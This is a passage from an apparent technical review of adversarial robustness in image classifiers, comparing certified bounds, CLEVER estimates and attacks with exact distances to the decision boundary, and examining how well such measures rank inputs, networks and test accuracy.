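| 1 | Random | 0.078 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| 1 | Least likely | 0.117 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.042 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| 2 | Random | 0.068 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
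| 2 | Least likely | 0.104 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

Weng and colleagues say their guarantees are within a factor of two to three of the exact distance. This is about right for Fast-Lin, where the factor is between 2.2 and 3.4, but for Fast-Lip on the network with two hidden layers, it is between 4.5 and 5.3.

Full LP is only slightly tighter than Fast-Lin, which agrees with the experiments Tang cites on relaxing each unit separately. The guarantees tend to be looser for rivals whose boundary is farther away, probably because more units are uncertain over a larger ball.

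Among the averages that fall below the exact distance, CLEVER's are the closest to it, and its ratio varies little. But an average ratio of 0.55 does not rule out scores above the true distance for individual images. Errors in CLEVER's slopes can also go unnoticed, because even the exact steepest slope usually gives a distance that is too small. A slope estimate that is too low raises the score but can still leave it below the true distance.

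Reluplex took between 38 seconds and six minutes per image to compute exact distances for networks with one hidden layer, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours for networks with two. Fast-Lin's bounds took less than seven milliseconds to compute in every case.

On the larger MNIST networks, Weng and colleagues could compare Fast-Lin and CLEVER only with attacks. For random target classes, Fast-Lin's average $l_\infty$ guarantee fell from 24% of the attack's distance with one hidden layer to 6% with three, while CLEVER's estimate stayed between 48% and 61%. The attack overestimated the true distance by 4% to 19% on the small networks, and a similar error on the larger ones would explain only a small part of Fast-Lin's decline.

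### The same method on different networks

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* compares Fast-Lip with exact distances on networks that separate handwritten 1s from 7s. Both GeoCert and a mixed-integer solver computed the exact distances for 128 images, and the two methods' average distances matched.

| Hidden layer sizes | Norm | Fast-Lip | Exact distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
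| 10, 50, 10 | $l_\infty$ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| 10, 50, 10 | $l_2$ | 1.289 | 1.555 | 0.83 |
| 20, 20 | $l_\infty$ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.71 |
| 20, 20 | $l_2$ | 1.319 | 1.607 | 0.82 |

Fast-Lip's $l_\infty$ ratio is 0.71 for the network with two hidden layers of 20 units, but it was about 0.2 for the deeper network in Weng and colleagues' comparison, which has the same hidden layer sizes. The tightness ratio therefore depends on the trained network as well as the method. The networks here have only two classes and were trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty may reduce the number of uncertain units or their effect on the margin, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the easier task.

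An exact method can also show that a guarantee is loose even if it doesn't finish its search. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver could find the exact $l_2$ distance within five minutes. But GeoCert started from Fast-Lip's guarantee and raised it by 3% to 28% on five randomly chosen images. Since the larger guarantees are also valid, Fast-Lip's guarantee was at most 78% of the exact distance for the image with the largest improvement and at most 97% for the image with the smallest.

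The Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated the distance by more in this study than in the comparison with Reluplex. GeoCert's exact $l_2$ distances were on average 31.6% smaller than the attack's, so the ratio of the attack's distance to the exact one was about 1.46. A perfect guarantee would have had a ratio of only 0.68 if it had been measured against the attack's distance instead of the exact one.

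### Searches against exact distances

Several attacks together can come much closer to the exact distance. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks on each image, including DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, PGD and random noise, and kept the shortest successful change. They computed exact $l_\infty$ distances with the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify. The test covered 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images on 18 small networks, nine for each dataset.

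The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The average for individual networks ranged from 0.3% to 8.8%. For all six architectures, the overestimate was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so a comparison based on attacks slightly exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training.

These averages leave out the images for which the solver could not prove it had found the minimum. On average, this excluded 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images, with 44% excluded for one CIFAR-10 network. Attacks may do worst on the excluded images. The networks were also weak classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because larger networks would have made the exact computation too slow.

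Giving the attacks more computation made little difference. With settings that required less computation, the pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer and overestimated the distance by 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The original experiment, including the exact solver and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours.

A user can also correct much of the overestimate, because a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact distances on average. Marro and Lombardi fitted other lines meant to lie above the exact distance for only 1% of images. On images left out of the fitting, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.2% for every network with the stronger attack settings, but it was 4.1% for one network with the settings that used less computation.

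A corrected distance is still an estimate. Fitting the correction requires exact distances for many images on the same network. The 1% error rate applies only to images from the same source as those used for fitting, not to inputs an adversary chooses.

These results support using several search algorithms to compute reference distances, as the flip-point study did. However, the networks here had only one or two hidden layers of ReLU units, so the errors may be larger in a network with 12 hidden layers and S-shaped activation functions. None of the three comparisons with exact distances tested the first-order estimate.

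### Ranking inputs

A poor estimate of distance can still rank inputs correctly. If an estimate were always a tenth of the true distance, its ranking would be perfect. Ranking errors arise when the tightness ratio varies between inputs. If the ratio varies between 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the estimate is certain to order two inputs correctly only if one is more than three times as far from the boundary as the other.

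In the flip-point study, the ratio of the estimate to the distance fell as distance increased. If one image is at distance 0.01 with a ratio of 0.5 and another is at distance 0.1 with a ratio of 0.05, the estimate is 0.005 for both, even though the second is ten times as far away. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not report how well the estimates ranked their images, so it is unclear how often this happened.

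There is more evidence for the gap between the top two logits, which Ngnawé and colleagues compared with $l_\infty$ distances from the FAB attack on networks trained for robustness. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the two rankings agree. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

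They also used the gap to detect images with a boundary distance of at most 8/255. The last column of the table gives the share of other images wrongly flagged when the threshold on the gap is set to catch 95% of these images.

| Networks | Kendall's $\tau$ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, DyART | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 17 other networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
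| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |

Agreement was weakest for the two networks trained with MMA and DyART. These methods adjust the margin at the boundary point, which may leave the gap at the image free to vary, but the study did not test this explanation. Among the ten tested CIFAR-10 networks trained for $l_2$ robustness, the MMA network again had the lowest $\tau$, but its value was much higher, at 0.66.

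Dividing the gap by the distance between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors gives the exact distance to the boundary at the last hidden layer. This correction changed $\tau$ by at most 0.04. It raised $\tau$ from 0.28 to 0.32 for the MMA network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART, so most of the disagreement for these two networks arises in the earlier layers. Ngnawé and colleagues did not divide the gap by the norm of the input gradient, so their results do not show whether the first-order estimate would rank images better.

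For the two weak cases, they trained a small additional network to predict the distance to the boundary from the last hidden layer's activations, using FAB distances for 5,000 training images. This raised $\tau$ to 0.57 for the MMA network and 0.62 for DyART. The last hidden layer thus contained information about the distance that the gap did not capture.

On the other networks, the gap can also save computation. Attacking only 500 images was enough to choose a threshold on the gap that estimated robust accuracy on the whole test set to within about three percentage points. For the MMA and DyART networks, the errors were 14.7 and 11.1 points.

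The FAB distances are upper bounds. To check them, the study compared accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of correctly classified images whose FAB distances were above 8/255. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. These small differences support the FAB distances near 8/255 but do not test them at every distance.

### Ranking networks

Weng and colleagues' exact distances show that an estimate or bound can rank two networks in the wrong order. For the runner-up class, the network with two hidden layers was slightly more robust than the network with one, with an average distance of 0.0423 compared with 0.0415. Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, Full LP and CLEVER all ranked it lower. For random rival classes, the network with one hidden layer was more robust, with 0.0777 compared with 0.0682. The guarantees and CLEVER gave the right order in this case, but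 the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a slightly larger distance for the network with two hidden layers, 0.0811 compared with 0.0806.

A guarantee that becomes looser with depth makes shallow networks look more robust relative to deep ones, and an attack that becomes less effective with depth has the opposite effect. Comparing both measures can reveal this bias. If the guarantee for one network exceeds the upper bound that the attack gives for another, the first is certainly more robust at that input. If the intervals overlap, it is uncertain which network is more robust.

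A more accurate boundary distance does not necessarily help rank networks by how well they classify new images. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, tested this on a public collection of 550 networks in eight groups. The networks in each group were trained on the same dataset with different settings. For each network, they averaged the boundary distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then ranked the networks by this average and compared the result with the ranking by test accuracy.

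| Distance used for ranking | Average $\tau$ | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate at the input | 0.24 | $-0.14$ | 0.68 |
| First-order estimate, first hidden layer | 0.51 | $-0.07$ | 0.80 |
| First-order estimate, all hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Constrained distance at the input | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

The first-order estimate at the input predicted test accuracy only weakly. Replacing it with DeepFool's repeated steps, which usually end much closer to the boundary, made the ranking worse, so the inaccuracy of the linear approximation does not fully explain the weak prediction.

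Mouton and colleagues argue that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction that is irrelevant to real images. In MNIST, for example, the pixels at the border are always black, so a network's response to changes there does not affect its test accuracy. Their constrained distance allows changes only along the directions in which the training images vary most, known as the principal components. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are these directions, the first-order estimate becomes

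$$\frac{g_j(x)}{\|P\,\nabla g_j(x)\|_2}.$$

With slopes $(3,4)$ and a margin of 14, the ordinary $l_2$ estimate is 2.8. If only the first coordinate may change, the estimate rises to $14/3 \approx 4.67$. The constrained distance in the table comes from a version of DeepFool that repeats this restricted step.

The constrained distance had the highest average $\tau$, but not for fully connected networks trained without batch normalisation (a method that rescales values inside a network during training). For these networks, its $\tau$ was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary first-order estimate and 0.54 for the first hidden layer.

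Restricting the directions can only increase the true distance to the boundary. The measure that best predicted test accuracy would therefore be unsuitable for judging robustness against an adversary, who can also change the border pixels.
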